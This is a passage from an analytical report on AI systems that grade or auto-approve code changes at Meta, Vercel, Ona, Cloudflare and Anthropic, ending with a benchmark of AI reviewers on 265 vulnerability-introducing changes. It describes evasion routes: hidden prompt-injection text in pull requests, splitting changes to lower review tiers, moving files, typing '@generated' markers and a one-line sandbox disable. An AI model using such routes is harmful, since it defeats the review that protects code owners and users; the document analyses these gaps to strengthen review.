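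The benefit to Meta is speed, but one of the reported figures is impossible as written. Adams and colleagues report that the median time from publishing a change to closing it was "over 330% lower" with RADAR than with human review. A 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. DX's *what are code reviews even for* interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%. It could also mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make RADAR's reduction about 77%. The time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%. Selection also affects these comparisons, because simple changes tend to go through quickly whoever reviews them.

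### From Meta to open source

RADAR excludes open-source code, but the open-source project PyTorch now uses a version of it. PyTorch began at Meta and is a widely used library for building AI models. In May 2026, PyTorch (2026) announced plans to reimplement RADAR to speed up reviews that were already easy rather than to lower its standards. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that by November the project's AI reviewer, GreenLight, could approve pull requests from PyTorch's own maintainers.

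PyTorch describes RADAR as "predicated on trust of the author" and planned to limit its approvals to changes by people who could already approve changes to the same files. This keeps out strangers who might test the system with a short, harmless-looking change. It does not help if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account or becomes a maintainer first, as Jia Tan did at xz.

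## Vercel's classifier of high-risk and low-risk pull requests

Vercel gave a general-purpose model, Google's Gemini, written instructions for grading the risk of a change, and the grade determined whether a person had to review it. Meta instead trained a risk score on past incidents. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes Vercel's system and its first results.

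The system covers one of Vercel's oldest and largest repositories, which holds the marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow, dashboards and internal tools. Programmers open more than 400 pull requests there a week on average. Each one used to need a colleague's approval and was merged an average of 29 hours after its author marked it ready. An AI agent now merges 58% of them without a human reviewer, and the average has fallen to 10.9 hours.

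### What the model reads and writes

Gemini receives a pull request's diff, title and description. It has no tools, so it can't open other files or run the code. It should label a change HIGH if it affects authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure, and a person must then approve the change. The LOW label is meant for visual changes, styling, tests, documentation, refactors and switched-off features.

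Vercel's classifier mostly grades pull requests by subject, but refactors and switched-off features fit that scheme poorly. A refactor counts as low-risk whatever part of the program it touches, because it is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged, so a rewrite of the password check belongs on both the high-risk and low-risk lists. A switched-off feature is harmless when it is merged, but becomes a risk when somebody turns it on, which may not require a pull request.

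The model must fill in four fields in a fixed order: lines quoted word for word from the diff, a rationale, a list of the changes, and the risk level. In Vercel's example, the model quotes a line that sets a text colour, explains that the change affects only the visual theme, and then writes LOW. The order matters because a language model chooses each word based on the words before it. If the risk level came first, the model might pick quotations to suit it. The idea is sensible, but Phamous and colleagues report no comparison of the two orders, so it is unclear how much it helps.

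Two fixed rules override the model. A pull request that changes 100 or more files is always high-risk. Any change to a path that Vercel protects through `CODEOWNERS`, a file that lists who must approve changes to which parts of a project, is in effect high-risk too. Both rules can only send more changes to human reviewers, so they may add false highs but never false lows. The first rule would mark the harmless renaming across 140 files from the earlier example as high-risk. But the rules would miss the one-word edit that makes every new customer a member of staff, unless someone had protected that file.

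Whoever submits a change could hide instructions in the text the model reads. Vercel strips invisible characters from the input, tests the classifier against three such attacks at every deployment, and never auto-approves changes from first-time contributors or other untrusted accounts. If the model's output is invalid, the change goes to a person. Phamous and colleagues argue that the worst result of a successful attack is the approval of one low-risk pull request. That seems wrong, since an attacker would try to get a high-risk one labelled low-risk. The restriction on untrusted accounts is better protection, though it has the same gap as PyTorch's.

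### The rollout

In the first phase, the model labelled every pull request, but the labels had no effect. Vercel's staff compared them with their own assessments and revised the instructions for about three weeks, until the classifier met accuracy thresholds that Vercel doesn't state in its post. In the second phase, the agent posted its label and reasoning as a comment, with a link that engineers could click if they thought the label was wrong. Vercel adds confirmed mistakes to its test set. The agent began approving low-risk changes in the third phase, though authors could still ask a colleague for a review.

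Vercel decided beforehand what would end the experiment:

- a revert rate above 5.1%, three times the usual 1.7%;
- more than 7.2 rollbacks a week, a rollback being a return of the live site to an earlier version;
- negative feeling among the engineers.

None of these happened. Setting limits in advance was good practice, but the first limit was loose. Vercel reverted only about 0.2% of low-risk changes during the experiment, so even if the limit had applied to those changes alone, the revert rate could have risen about 25-fold before reaching it.

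### The 8% of security changes graded low-risk

The classifier graded 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high-risk. It graded the other 8% of security changes low, although Vercel's definition counts all security changes as high-risk. If 20 of the 400 weekly pull requests concerned security, the classifier would grade one or two of them low each week, or about 80 a year. Most of these would probably contain no vulnerability, and the `CODEOWNERS` rule would send some to a person anyway.

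The finding that 92% of security changes got the right grade depends on which changes someone counted as security changes. Phamous and colleagues write only that they checked the classifier against "our own assessment of risk". They don't explain who made that assessment, whether those people had already seen the model's label, or how many security changes there were. If the classifier graded 23 out of 25 correctly, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 98%, whereas 230 out of 250 would narrow the range to 88% to 95%.

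A larger problem is that people can overlook the same things as the model. For example, a seemingly minor change might make the online shop's login page return customers to the page they came from, using an address in the link they clicked. An attacker could then send customers a genuine link to the shop that forwards them to a fake login page after they log in. If neither the model nor the person checking its labels recognises this as a security change, the miss isn't counted and the 92% stays the same. The classifier's recall on all security-relevant changes is therefore probably lower than its recall on those that people recognised.

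### Low unless proven high

Phamous and colleagues tuned the classifier to err toward HIGH, but they also write that it defaults to LOW if it can't find evidence of risk in the code. These statements can both be true if the classifier leans toward HIGH when the evidence is ambiguous and defaults to LOW when it finds none.

Defaulting to LOW is a weakness when the danger lies in something missing. Suppose a diff adds a page that displays an order without checking whose order it is. Each new line is fine on its own. A careful model might quote the line that fetches the order and flag that the check may be missing, but it can't look for the check in the rest of the program. If it assumes that the check exists elsewhere, it has no evidence of risk to quote and rates the change LOW.

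Meta's AI reviewer has the opposite default and accepts a change only if every part of it fits a safe category. Vercel could similarly require evidence that the changes to each file are harmless before allowing a LOW rating, such as the line the model quotes in Vercel's own example. The classifier would then wrongly rate more low-risk pull requests HIGH.

At present the classifier seems to produce few false highs, at least on the easiest changes. It graded 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes high-risk, and misgraded security changes at 20 to 40 times those rates. This suggests that it isn't strongly biased towards false highs. But changes such as a new colour setting are easy to grade. Refactors and ordinary interface changes are harder, and their rates of false highs might be much higher, but Phamous and colleagues don't report them.

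### No reverts in 671 changes

During the experiment, Vercel merged 671 low-risk pull requests without review and reverted none of them. Reviewers checked another 513 low-risk pull requests, of which Vercel reverted two (0.39%).

What can a run of 671 without a revert show? If *p* is the true revert rate and the changes are independent of each other, the chance of such a run is

*(1 − p)⁶⁷¹*

If the true revert rate were 0.1%, zero reverts in 671 changes would happen about half the time, so the result can't rule that rate out. At 0.45% it would happen about 5% of the time, and at 0.6% less than 2%. Phamous and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion. When the count is zero, the interval's upper end at 95% confidence is 1.96² / (*n* + 1.96²), which for *n* = 671 is 3.84 / 674.84, or 0.57%. They round this to 0.6% and note that it is below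 their safety threshold of 1%. The calculation is sound, as long as later changes resemble these and Vercel waited long enough for any reverts to happen.

The comparison with the 513 reviewed changes is much weaker. Phamous and colleagues say that skipping review made no measurable difference, but with only two reverts in total, a difference would have been hard to detect. Even if review had no effect, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. People also chose which changes to review, presumably including the ones they felt less sure of, so the two groups differed from the start, as with Meta's figures.

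The headline figure of 58% is also hard to reconcile with these counts. The 671 pull requests that skipped review are 57% of the 1,184 low-risk ones. Since every high-risk pull request needed human review, the share of *all* pull requests that skipped it must have been below 57%. The 58% may come from a later period, or it may be a share of only the low-risk pull requests.

### Why reverts say little about security

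A revert happens when someone notices a problem, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Broken pages and failed builds often lead to quick reverts. *Why are Commits being Reverted?* (Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues, 2016) found that programmers had reverted between 1% and 5% of commits in six projects, two of them at Sony Mobile. The median delay before a revert ranged from one to 35 days, depending on the project.

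Vulnerabilities usually take far longer to surface. *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that Bandara and colleagues found vulnerabilities lasted 511 days on average in open-source JavaScript projects. This is the closest figure for Vercel's repository, a web application built with the JavaScript framework Next.js. At over 400 pull requests a week, Vercel's 1,184 low-risk changes amount to perhaps a month's work.

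These figures allow a rough estimate of what the zero can rule out. If people discovered vulnerabilities at a steady rate and took 511 days on average, they would find about 6% within the first 30 days. Even if Vercel responded to every discovery with a revert, the share of changes that contained a vulnerability could be far higher than the share it reverted:

0.57% / 0.06 ≈ 10%

So a revert rate of at most 0.57% is compatible with vulnerabilities in up to one in ten unreviewed changes. The true share is surely much lower, because many of these changes are to colours and documentation. But we infer this from our general knowledge of such changes, and the absence of reverts adds very little evidence.

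The estimate is crude, and faster discovery would tighten it. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, found that Linux kernel developers fixed 57% of bugs within a year, but that figure covers bugs of every kind. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, found that the median security flaw in the kernel was over three years old when fixed in 2022–25, and 4.9 years old when fixed in 2026.

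Beale also found that in the summer of 2026 developers were fixing older kernel code at about three times the earlier rate. That code already existed, so a fall in its quality can't explain the increase. People were searching harder, probably with AI tools. A change can therefore go years with no known bugs just because nobody has looked at it closely.

Some direct evidence also suggests that revert rates don't rise with security problems. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared pull requests by five coding agents with pull requests by people. A pattern-matching program found suspicious code, such as hard-coded passwords, in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Yet projects reverted similar shares of each, 10.5% of Claude Code's and 11.5% of people's. The patterns are only warning signs, many of them presumably harmless, and Claude Code's pull requests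 were much longer than the others. Kraishan also identified reverts from commit messages, and so missed code that somebody quietly rewrote.

Counting later fixes would capture more than counting reverts. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human ones. The pull requests that needed a fix looked almost the same as the others when they were merged, which suggests they would be hard to identify in advance.

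Security fixes are so rare, however, that their rates are hard to compare even in large studies. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed code in 182 projects for about a year and counted security fixes separately from reverts and other bug fixes. They estimated that lines written by AI agents needed security fixes at 1.2 times the human rate, with a plausible range of 0.82 to 1.75. They also found that agents' code needed more upkeep relative to people's in projects that merged more pull requests without review. This is only an association, and "upkeep" includes changes unrelated to faults.

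Results of this kind are also sensitive to method. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, and their result for corrective repairs depended on how they sorted the repairs by purpose.

Vercel's *Agent responsibly* warns that review alone can't keep up with AI-written code, and describes a further defence, which is to release each change to a fraction of visitors first and withdraw it automatically if the service gets worse. This should limit the damage from slow queries and crashes. But it is unlikely to reveal a page that shows customers each other's orders, because that page can still load quickly and without crashing.

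A random check like the one suggested for Meta would be more informative. If security specialists read 300 of the changes that skipped review and found nothing, Vercel could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% contained a flaw that such a reading would catch.

### What human review had been catching

Vercel's best argument for giving up reviews is that mandatory review "was already theater", as Phamous and colleagues put it. Before the experiment, human reviewers had approved over half of the pull requests without comment, and 18% in under five minutes.

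Reviewers' silence is weaker evidence than Vercel suggests, because if one change in a hundred is flawed, even a perfect reviewer will have nothing to say about the other 99. Reviewers asked for corrections to 0.9% of low-risk changes. At that rate, they would have sent back about six of the 671 that skipped review (or about 14, if the 0.9% is a share of all low-risk changes and not just the reviewed ones). Vercel reverted none of the 671, so any such faults either were trivial or are still there. Even so, reviewing all 671 would have been a lot of work for about six corrections, most of them probably minor.

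The one rollback during the experiment that involved an incident also supports Vercel's case. Somebody had changed a redirect in the site's middleware, the code that handles a visitor's request before the page does. The classifier correctly graded the change high-risk, but the person who reviewed it missed the fault, then approved and merged the change. One case can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates that a high-risk grade helps only if the reviewer finds the fault.

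Having fewer routine reviews may also have improved the important ones. Reviewers' workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and the wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9. The share of high-risk changes on which reviewers raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Among the 261 high-risk changes in that sample, roughly 55 more received a security comment than would have at the old rate. If even a few of those comments stopped a real vulnerability, the gain could outweigh the harm from several high-risk changes misclassified as low-risk. It is hard to tell how many did, because reviewers may mention security when they see a warning label, whether or not they have found a problem. The share of high-risk changes that they approved with barely a look also stayed at about 12%.

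### Ona's policy on changing the model

Ona, a company that sells AI coding agents, introduced a similar system in March 2026. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) lists six conditions for a low-risk change. It must have fewer than 1,000 changed lines and must not touch database migrations, login and permission logic, infrastructure, audit logging, or the definitions of the messages that programs exchange. An AI agent checks these conditions and also reviews the code, so unlike Vercel's classifier, it grades a change by the faults it finds as well as by what the change touches. A person always clicks the merge button, but the policy doesn't require them to read the change. Stark reports much faster approvals but gives no figures for reverts, incidents or misgraded changes.

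Ona's policy treats replacing the AI model as a material change and requires the company's head of product design and engineering to approve changes to the way the system evaluates code. Phamous and colleagues mention no such rule at Vercel. They name Gemini but not the version, although their 92% applies only to the model and instructions they tested. A newer model might do better or worse, so Vercel would have to measure the rate again.

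Stark is less consistent about this than the policy, writing elsewhere in the post, "Swap the model and the system still works." That is true of some of Ona's conditions, since a simple script can count lines or detect a database migration. But deciding whether a change affects permission logic can take judgement, particularly when the file name doesn't indicate this, so changing the model may well change the answer.

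## Cloudflare and Anthropic: review depth set by the size of the change

Vercel and Ona grade a change to decide whether a colleague has to review it, while Cloudflare, whose network speeds up and protects websites, uses the grade to decide how many AI models review it. A few lines of ordinary code assign Cloudflare's grade before any model runs, and a low grade means a cheaper AI review. Anthropic's reviewer also spends less effort on trivial changes.

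### Cloudflare's three tiers

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that reviews the company's internal merge requests. A full review uses specialised AI agents for security, performance, code quality, documentation and other subjects. Another model, the coordinator, removes duplicate and doubtful findings and then approves or blocks the change.

Cloudflare published a simplified version of the code that picks the tier. The first of these conditions that a change meets decides the outcome:

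1. It touches more than 50 files, or any file on a list of security-sensitive paths: full review.
2. It adds and removes no more than 10 lines in total, in no more than 20 files: trivial.
3. It adds and removes no more than 100 lines in total, in no more than 20 files: lite.
4. Anything else: full review.

An edited line counts twice, because a diff shows it as one line removed and one added. The one-character refund change from the online shop therefore counts as two lines and is classed as trivial, while the harmless renaming across 140 files gets a full review.

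These are the figures for the 30 days to 9 April 2026:

| Tier | What runs | Reviews | Share | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | The coordinator and one general reviewer | 24,529 | 19% | $0.20 |
| Lite | Four agents, including the coordinator, code quality and documentation | 27,558 | 21% | $0.67 |
| Full | Seven or more agents, including security | 78,611 | 60% | $1.68 |

The table counts reviews, and the average merge request had 2.7 of them because the system runs again when the author submits fixes. A lite review probably has no security specialist, since Cloudflare mentions one only under the full tier, but it doesn't name the fourth agent in a lite review. A trivial review also gets a weaker coordinator, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet instead of the larger Claude Opus.

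The coordinator leans towards approval in every tier, and a single warning on an otherwise clean change doesn't prevent approval. Cloudflare writes that the system isn't a replacement for human review, "at least not yet", but doesn't say whether the coordinator's approval can replace a colleague's.

### A one-line edit in a build file

Suppose somebody edits one line of a build file, which holds the instructions for turning source code into a working program:

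```
- set(ENABLE_SANDBOX ON)
+ set(ENABLE_SANDBOX OFF)
```

The change makes the program run without its sandbox. It touches one file and counts as two lines. The rule uses only file paths and the number of files and lines changed, so the word "sandbox" doesn't affect the depth of review. At least seven agents review the change if `CMakeLists.txt` is on the list of security-sensitive paths; otherwise, the change is classed as trivial and gets one general reviewer.

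So the outcome depends on the path list, which Cloudflare hasn't published in full. Cloudflare gives `auth/` and `crypto/` as examples and says any path that sounds "even remotely security-related" qualifies. `CMakeLists.txt` doesn't sound security-related, so the edit would probably be classed as trivial. The xz change, with 25 added and removed lines in a file of the same name, would have been classed as lite. Debian's two deleted lines would have received a full review because they were in `crypto/rand/md_rand.c`. The attempted Linux backdoor, two lines in `kernel/exit.c`, would probably have been classed as trivial.

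A general reviewer might still notice that the build file turns off a sandbox. Cloudflare lets its reviewers open other files and search the code, so even a trivial review can look beyond the diff. A full review might not help much in this case, because Cloudflare instructs the security specialist not to make "defense-in-depth suggestions when primary defenses are adequate", and a sandbox is a second defence of that kind. The instruction is about suggesting new protections, but a model could easily apply it to the removal of an existing one.

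A clear advantage of a fixed rule over Vercel's classifier is that instructions hidden in a description can't change the tier. But an author can still lower the tier by splitting a 60-line change into six smaller ones, which get six trivial reviews instead of one lite review. Moving a file out of `auth/` might also work, because the published code checks only the file's new path.

Cloudflare's filter creates another gap, because it removes files that Cloudflare regards as noise before the agents read a diff. These include lock files, which record the exact versions of the outside libraries that a program uses. An edit to a lock file can replace a sound library with a malicious one. The filter also drops files with a marker such as `@generated` near the top, and anyone can type that marker. Cloudflare exempted database migrations because tools often mark them as generated even though they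 need review.

### What the lighter reviews save

Cloudflare spent roughly $155,000 on reviews that month. It would have spent about $64,000 more if every trivial and lite review had cost as much as the average full one. The real saving is smaller, because a full review of a short change should cost less than average.

The earlier inequality for human reading, *p × h × L > c*, applies here too. A full review costs at most about $1.48 more than a trivial one. Suppose each flaw that a trivial review misses would cost $50,000, and the specialists would catch one in ten of them. A full review then pays for itself if more than one trivial change in about 3,400 contains such a flaw. That threshold is low, so on these invented figures the price of the models is a poor reason to leave out the security specialist.

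The better reason to limit the number of agents is to save engineers' time. More agents produce more comments, some of them wrong, and the two minutes an engineer spends dismissing a false alarm probably cost the company more than the extra agents did. Cloudflare keeps findings to about 1.2 per review so that engineers don't learn to ignore them.

Cloudflare's figures don't measure how many flaws the lighter tiers miss. It reports findings by specialist, not by tier, and its table leaves out the general reviewer that handles trivial changes. (Cloudflare also claims that the security specialist has the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but in the same table the code-quality specialist rated 6,460 of its 74,898 findings critical, almost 9%.) Running a full review on a random 1,000 trivial changes would cost at most about $1,500 extra. This would identify what the specialists find beyond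 the lighter review, but not the flaws they miss themselves.

### Anthropic's 31% and 84%

Anthropic began selling a code reviewer in March. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) gives an average price of $15–25 per review, over ten times what Cloudflare pays, and an average time of about 20 minutes. Several agents look for bugs at once, then the system checks their findings and ranks them by severity. Large or complex pull requests get more agents, while trivial ones get "a lightweight pass".

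Anthropic doesn't explain how the system recognises a trivial change. One published method is to have a model judge. skills.sh's *code-review* reproduces a review command from the open-source project pipecat, in which a small Claude model first checks whether a pull request needs review. One reason to skip review is a "trivial change that is obviously correct". This is somewhat circular, because the small model has to review the change, at least briefly, to know that it is correct. It could also misjudge a dangerous change, since even Apple's extra `goto fail` might have looked obviously harmless.

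Anthropic had been using Code Review on nearly all its own pull requests for months, and it reports how often the system found something:

| Lines changed | Pull requests with findings | Average number of issues |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 31% | 0.5 |
| Over 1,000 | 84% | 7.5 |

The table doesn't show that small changes are safe, because it counts only what Code Review reported. The 69% of small pull requests without findings include any flawed ones that the reviewer missed. Code Review also uses more agents to read larger changes more closely, which may explain some of the gap between large and small changes.

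The findings also vary in importance. Anthropic's product documentation, *Code Review*, divides them into important bugs, "nits" that needn't hold up a merge, and bugs that were there before the change. On TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, Code Review found that neighbouring code was wiping stored encryption keys at every sync. That finding was useful, but it doesn't show how dangerous the change under review was. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a reviewer at Anthropic that spent most of its effort on such older code. Anthropic doesn't break down the kinds of finding by size of change, and a count that mixes them can't measure risk.

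Even taken at face value, the figures suggest that short changes have more issues per line. Pull requests under 50 lines average half an issue, which is more than one per 100 lines, while those over 1,000 lines average 7.5 issues, or fewer than 0.75 per 100. The 5ESS data showed the same pattern.

Anthropic adds that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. This suggests few false alarms, although engineers may have ignored some wrong comments instead of marking them. The figure doesn't measure recall, because it excludes problems the reviewer missed.

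### A routine line that would have broken authentication

An example from Anthropic shows that a low rate of findings doesn't rule out a serious one. An engineer changed one line of a live service, and the diff looked like one that colleagues would approve at a glance. Code Review rated it critical because it would have broken the service's authentication, the check on who is making a request. The engineer fixed the problem before merging and said they wouldn't have caught it alone.

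Anthropic doesn't explain whether the line would have locked legitimate users out, causing an outage, or let strangers in, creating a vulnerability. Either way, the harm would have been far out of proportion to the size of the diff. The case also supports Anthropic's approach, because even if this change got only the lightweight pass, that pass caught the problem. But a company naturally picks a success for a product launch, and one success can't show how many similar lines got through.

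### A bug that passed every review

Six weeks later, Anthropic described a bug in Claude Code, which normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.

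According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, the change had passed several human and automated code reviews, two kinds of automated test and a period of use by staff. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, after spending more than a week tracing its cause.

Anthropic then reran Code Review on the pull requests that caused the bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found it when given access to all the repositories needed to understand the change, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. The wording suggests that both models had the same repositories, in which case the change of model explains the different results. But Anthropic reports no run of Opus 4.7 *without* the extra repositories, so it is unclear whether the model needed them. Anthropic evidently thought it did, because it began letting Code Review read additional repositories.

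This test covered a single bug, and Anthropic already knew where it was. Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts Opus 4.7 had or how many false alarms it raised. The bug wasn't a vulnerability, but it resembles the vulnerabilities that Chen and colleagues traced to files outside the diff, and here the evidence may have been outside the repository. Anthropic's course page *ai in the pr review loop* gives a simpler example from an insurer's website. The reviewer objects that a page requests data too often, which it could detect only because it had read a separate planning file that sets the limit.

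Line counts don't help determine when a reviewer needs such context. The bug came from more than one pull request, and Anthropic doesn't give their sizes. Cloudflare's rule measures each merge request separately, so a change split across several of them could get only light reviews.

### From comments to approvals

In March, Anthropic wrote that Code Review wouldn't approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". But in October, *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) explained that a classifier now decides whether a change to Claude Code needs approval from no one, one person or two people. Changes to some paths always need a person's approval. Every pull request also gets a separate AI security review, and an unresolved finding blocks the merge. At Cloudflare, by contrast, a short change can miss the security specialist.

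They report that the share of merged pull requests that the team had to revert fell by more than 40% between June and September, while the number of merges more than doubled. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth. The team made several changes to its process, so the drop in the share can't be attributed to the classifier alone. Reverts are also a poor measure of security.

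Customers can now do something similar. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* that in November Anthropic launched a test version of a set of agents that can review, repair and approve pull requests. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Claude Ship* that Code Review now comes in three depths: Quick, Standard and Deep.

The customer writes a policy file that determines how changes are approved. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* says that a rule can depend on file paths, the number of changed lines or a model's judgement of risk, and that when several rules match, the strictest applies. A company could therefore let Claude approve every change under ten lines, except in folders where another rule requires a person. Anthropic warns that a rule allowing Claude to approve doesn't itself start a code review, so Claude can approve a change "that nothing has reviewed".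 Under such a policy, a short change could get less scrutiny than a spelling correction gets at Cloudflare.

Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, argues that a classifier should only ever add reviewers, never remove them. Mawer also objects that Anthropic's permissive starter policy leaves unguarded the files that steer AI agents. Those files contain plain English, and a line count is an especially bad measure of what an edit to them can do. For example, Anthropic's April postmortem describes a two-sentence instruction that told Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more, and to write even less between steps. Weeks of internal testing revealed no problem, but a broader test later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

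## A test on 265 real changes that introduced vulnerabilities

Meta, Vercel, Cloudflare and Anthropic can't say how many vulnerabilities their AI reviewers miss, because nobody knows how many the merged changes contain. Researchers can instead test a reviewer on old changes that later turned out to be flawed. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with SecPRBench, a test built from 265 changes to nine widely used programs. The programs include Firefox, the encryption library OpenSSL, and V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome.

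Most earlier tests of this kind created flawed changes by reversing later fixes. The resulting diffs contain little besides the lines relevant to the flaw, which makes the reviewer's job easier. Yang and colleagues used each change as its author wrote it, including any unrelated edits.

### Tracing each flaw to its origin

A security advisory usually identifies the commit that repaired a flaw, but not the one that introduced it. So for flaws repaired between January 2025 and June 2026, an AI agent traced the project's history back from the repair to the change that seemed responsible. The agent, which ran mainly on Claude Sonnet 5, also drafted an explanation of each flaw for use in marking.

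Such tracing often picks the wrong change, so Yang and colleagues checked it by attacking the program. They ran an input that triggers the flaw on the program before the suspect change, after the change, and after the change with the repair added. The flaw had to appear in the second version only. Automated checks, mostly of this kind, settled 217 cases. People decided the other 48, where an attack alone wasn't enough. For example, one Firefox flaw depended on the timing of two simultaneous operations, and the usual memory checker reported no error.

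Each change could span up to 30 files and 2,000 added and removed lines, with no minimum. Yang and colleagues left out changes that touched only documentation, tests, build metadata or the versions of outside libraries. These are probably the changes a company would be quickest to let through unread. The dot in xz, which was in a build file, might not have qualified for the test.

Developers had merged all 265 changes before anyone reported the flaws. The set therefore excludes vulnerabilities that reviewers caught before merging, which were presumably easier to spot on average. It also excludes flaws that nobody has found yet, which may be even harder to spot. Because the set contains only cases that people let through, the results can't show whether AI reviewers are better than people.

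### What counts as finding the flaw

The reviewer received the diff, the commit message and the whole program as it stood after the change. It could open and search any file but had no access to the web, the project's history or the original review discussion. Vercel's classifier sees only the diff, title and description.

Most of the models had instructions to look for security failures, follow the change into the surrounding code and not treat the author's stated intention as evidence of safety. Each had up to an hour per change. The results therefore show what a model can find when asked to look for vulnerabilities, a more favourable setting than a quick check of whether a change looks routine.

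A reviewer returned a list of findings, which could be empty. It earned credit only if at least one finding explained what triggers the flaw, which operation becomes unsafe and which protection fails. In one case from Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, a change made a function expect a table's number in one numbering scheme while an unchanged caller still supplied it in another. A finding that connected the function's new expectation to the unchanged caller would earn credit even without a working attack, but a general warning about that call would not.

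Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, marked the findings. It wrote down three to six conditions that distinguish the flaw from similar ones nearby, compared the findings with those conditions, and then checked that the flaw was present in the code. When the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same reports, the two models agreed on 96.9% of the 2,143 that contained any findings. Yang and colleagues also checked 50 of the marks themselves, with some help from AI. They agreed with both models in all 25 cases where the models had agreed, and with Opus in 21 of the 25 where the models had differed.

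Opus 5.5 was both a judge and one of the models tested, but it doesn't seem to have favoured itself. When it replaced Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, it gained four detections that Sonnet had rejected and lost three that Sonnet had accepted. Shared errors are harder to rule out, because both judges and the model that drafted most of the explanations come from Anthropic. A check of 25 sampled agreements found no mistakes, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%.

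### Recall from 32.5% to 78.1%

Eight models reviewed every change once:

| Model | Flaws found, of 265 | Recall | Estimated cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76.2% | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 74.7% | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59.2% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 55.8% | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 55.5% | $0.02 |
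| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% | $3.33 |

The differences among the top four models are small enough to be due to chance. The harder flaws separate those four from the rest. On flaws that only one to three of the other models found, each of the top four had a recall of 48–57%, compared with 10–19% for Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-6 luna.

Even the best model missed more than a fifth of the flaws, and a busy developer would miss more. Reviewers often returned several findings, and the correct one wasn't always at the top. Someone who read only the first finding from any of the top four would have learned of the flaw in somewhere between 45% and 58% of cases. (The range is wide because the judge didn't always record which finding had earned the credit.)

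One model's results are a poor guide to its successor's. With the same tools and settings, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found. This supports Ona's policy of treating a new model as a material change, although here the new model did better. A smaller model does not always save money either. In this test, Sonnet 5 found 39 fewer flaws than the larger Opus 5.5 and cost nearly twice as much per review, because it wrote over four times as much text.

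Some models may have seen the repairs in their training data. For five models, Yang and colleagues could compare adjusted recall on flaws repaired before and after the model's training data ended. Recall was 6.5 to 9.7 points lower on the later flaws for four of them and 2.6 points higher for GPT-6 sol, but all five differences could be chance. The researchers couldn't make this comparison for three of the top four models, so we don't know how much remembering the repairs helped those models. The training data for Grok 4.6 and Opus 5.5 extended to the end of the period, and GLM 5.3's cutoff date isn't public.

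### The 23 flaws that none of the eight found

Together the eight models found 242 of the flaws, leaving 23. If each model's misses were independent of the others', the expected number of flaws that all eight missed would be the product of their miss rates multiplied by 265:

*0.219 × 0.238 × 0.253 × 0.260 × 0.408 × 0.442 × 0.445 × 0.675 × 265 ≈ 0.05*

The actual number is over 400 times that. The same calculation for Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 gives between three and four flaws that all three would miss, but all three missed 27. A company that has a second model check the first therefore gains much less than it would expect from their separate recall figures, even when the models come from different developers.

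Yang and colleagues can't tell why the misses overlap so much. Some flaws may be hard for any model to find, the marking criteria may have been too strict for some of them, or the judge may have made the same mistake eight times. Still, at least one model reported something about each of the 23 changes, and at least four models did so for nearly all of them.

### Nine lines in curl

Overall, reviewers that missed a flaw reported a different problem much more often than they reported nothing. The eight models missed a flaw 779 times in total. In 68% of those cases, the reviewer reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. In another 22%, it opened such a file but reported nothing. In most of the remaining cases, it reported problems in other files.

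The 68% figure overstates how close the reviewers came. The median change touched only four files, so a reviewer that reported anything had a good chance of naming a relevant file. But about half of these reports named a relevant function, which is harder to do by luck.

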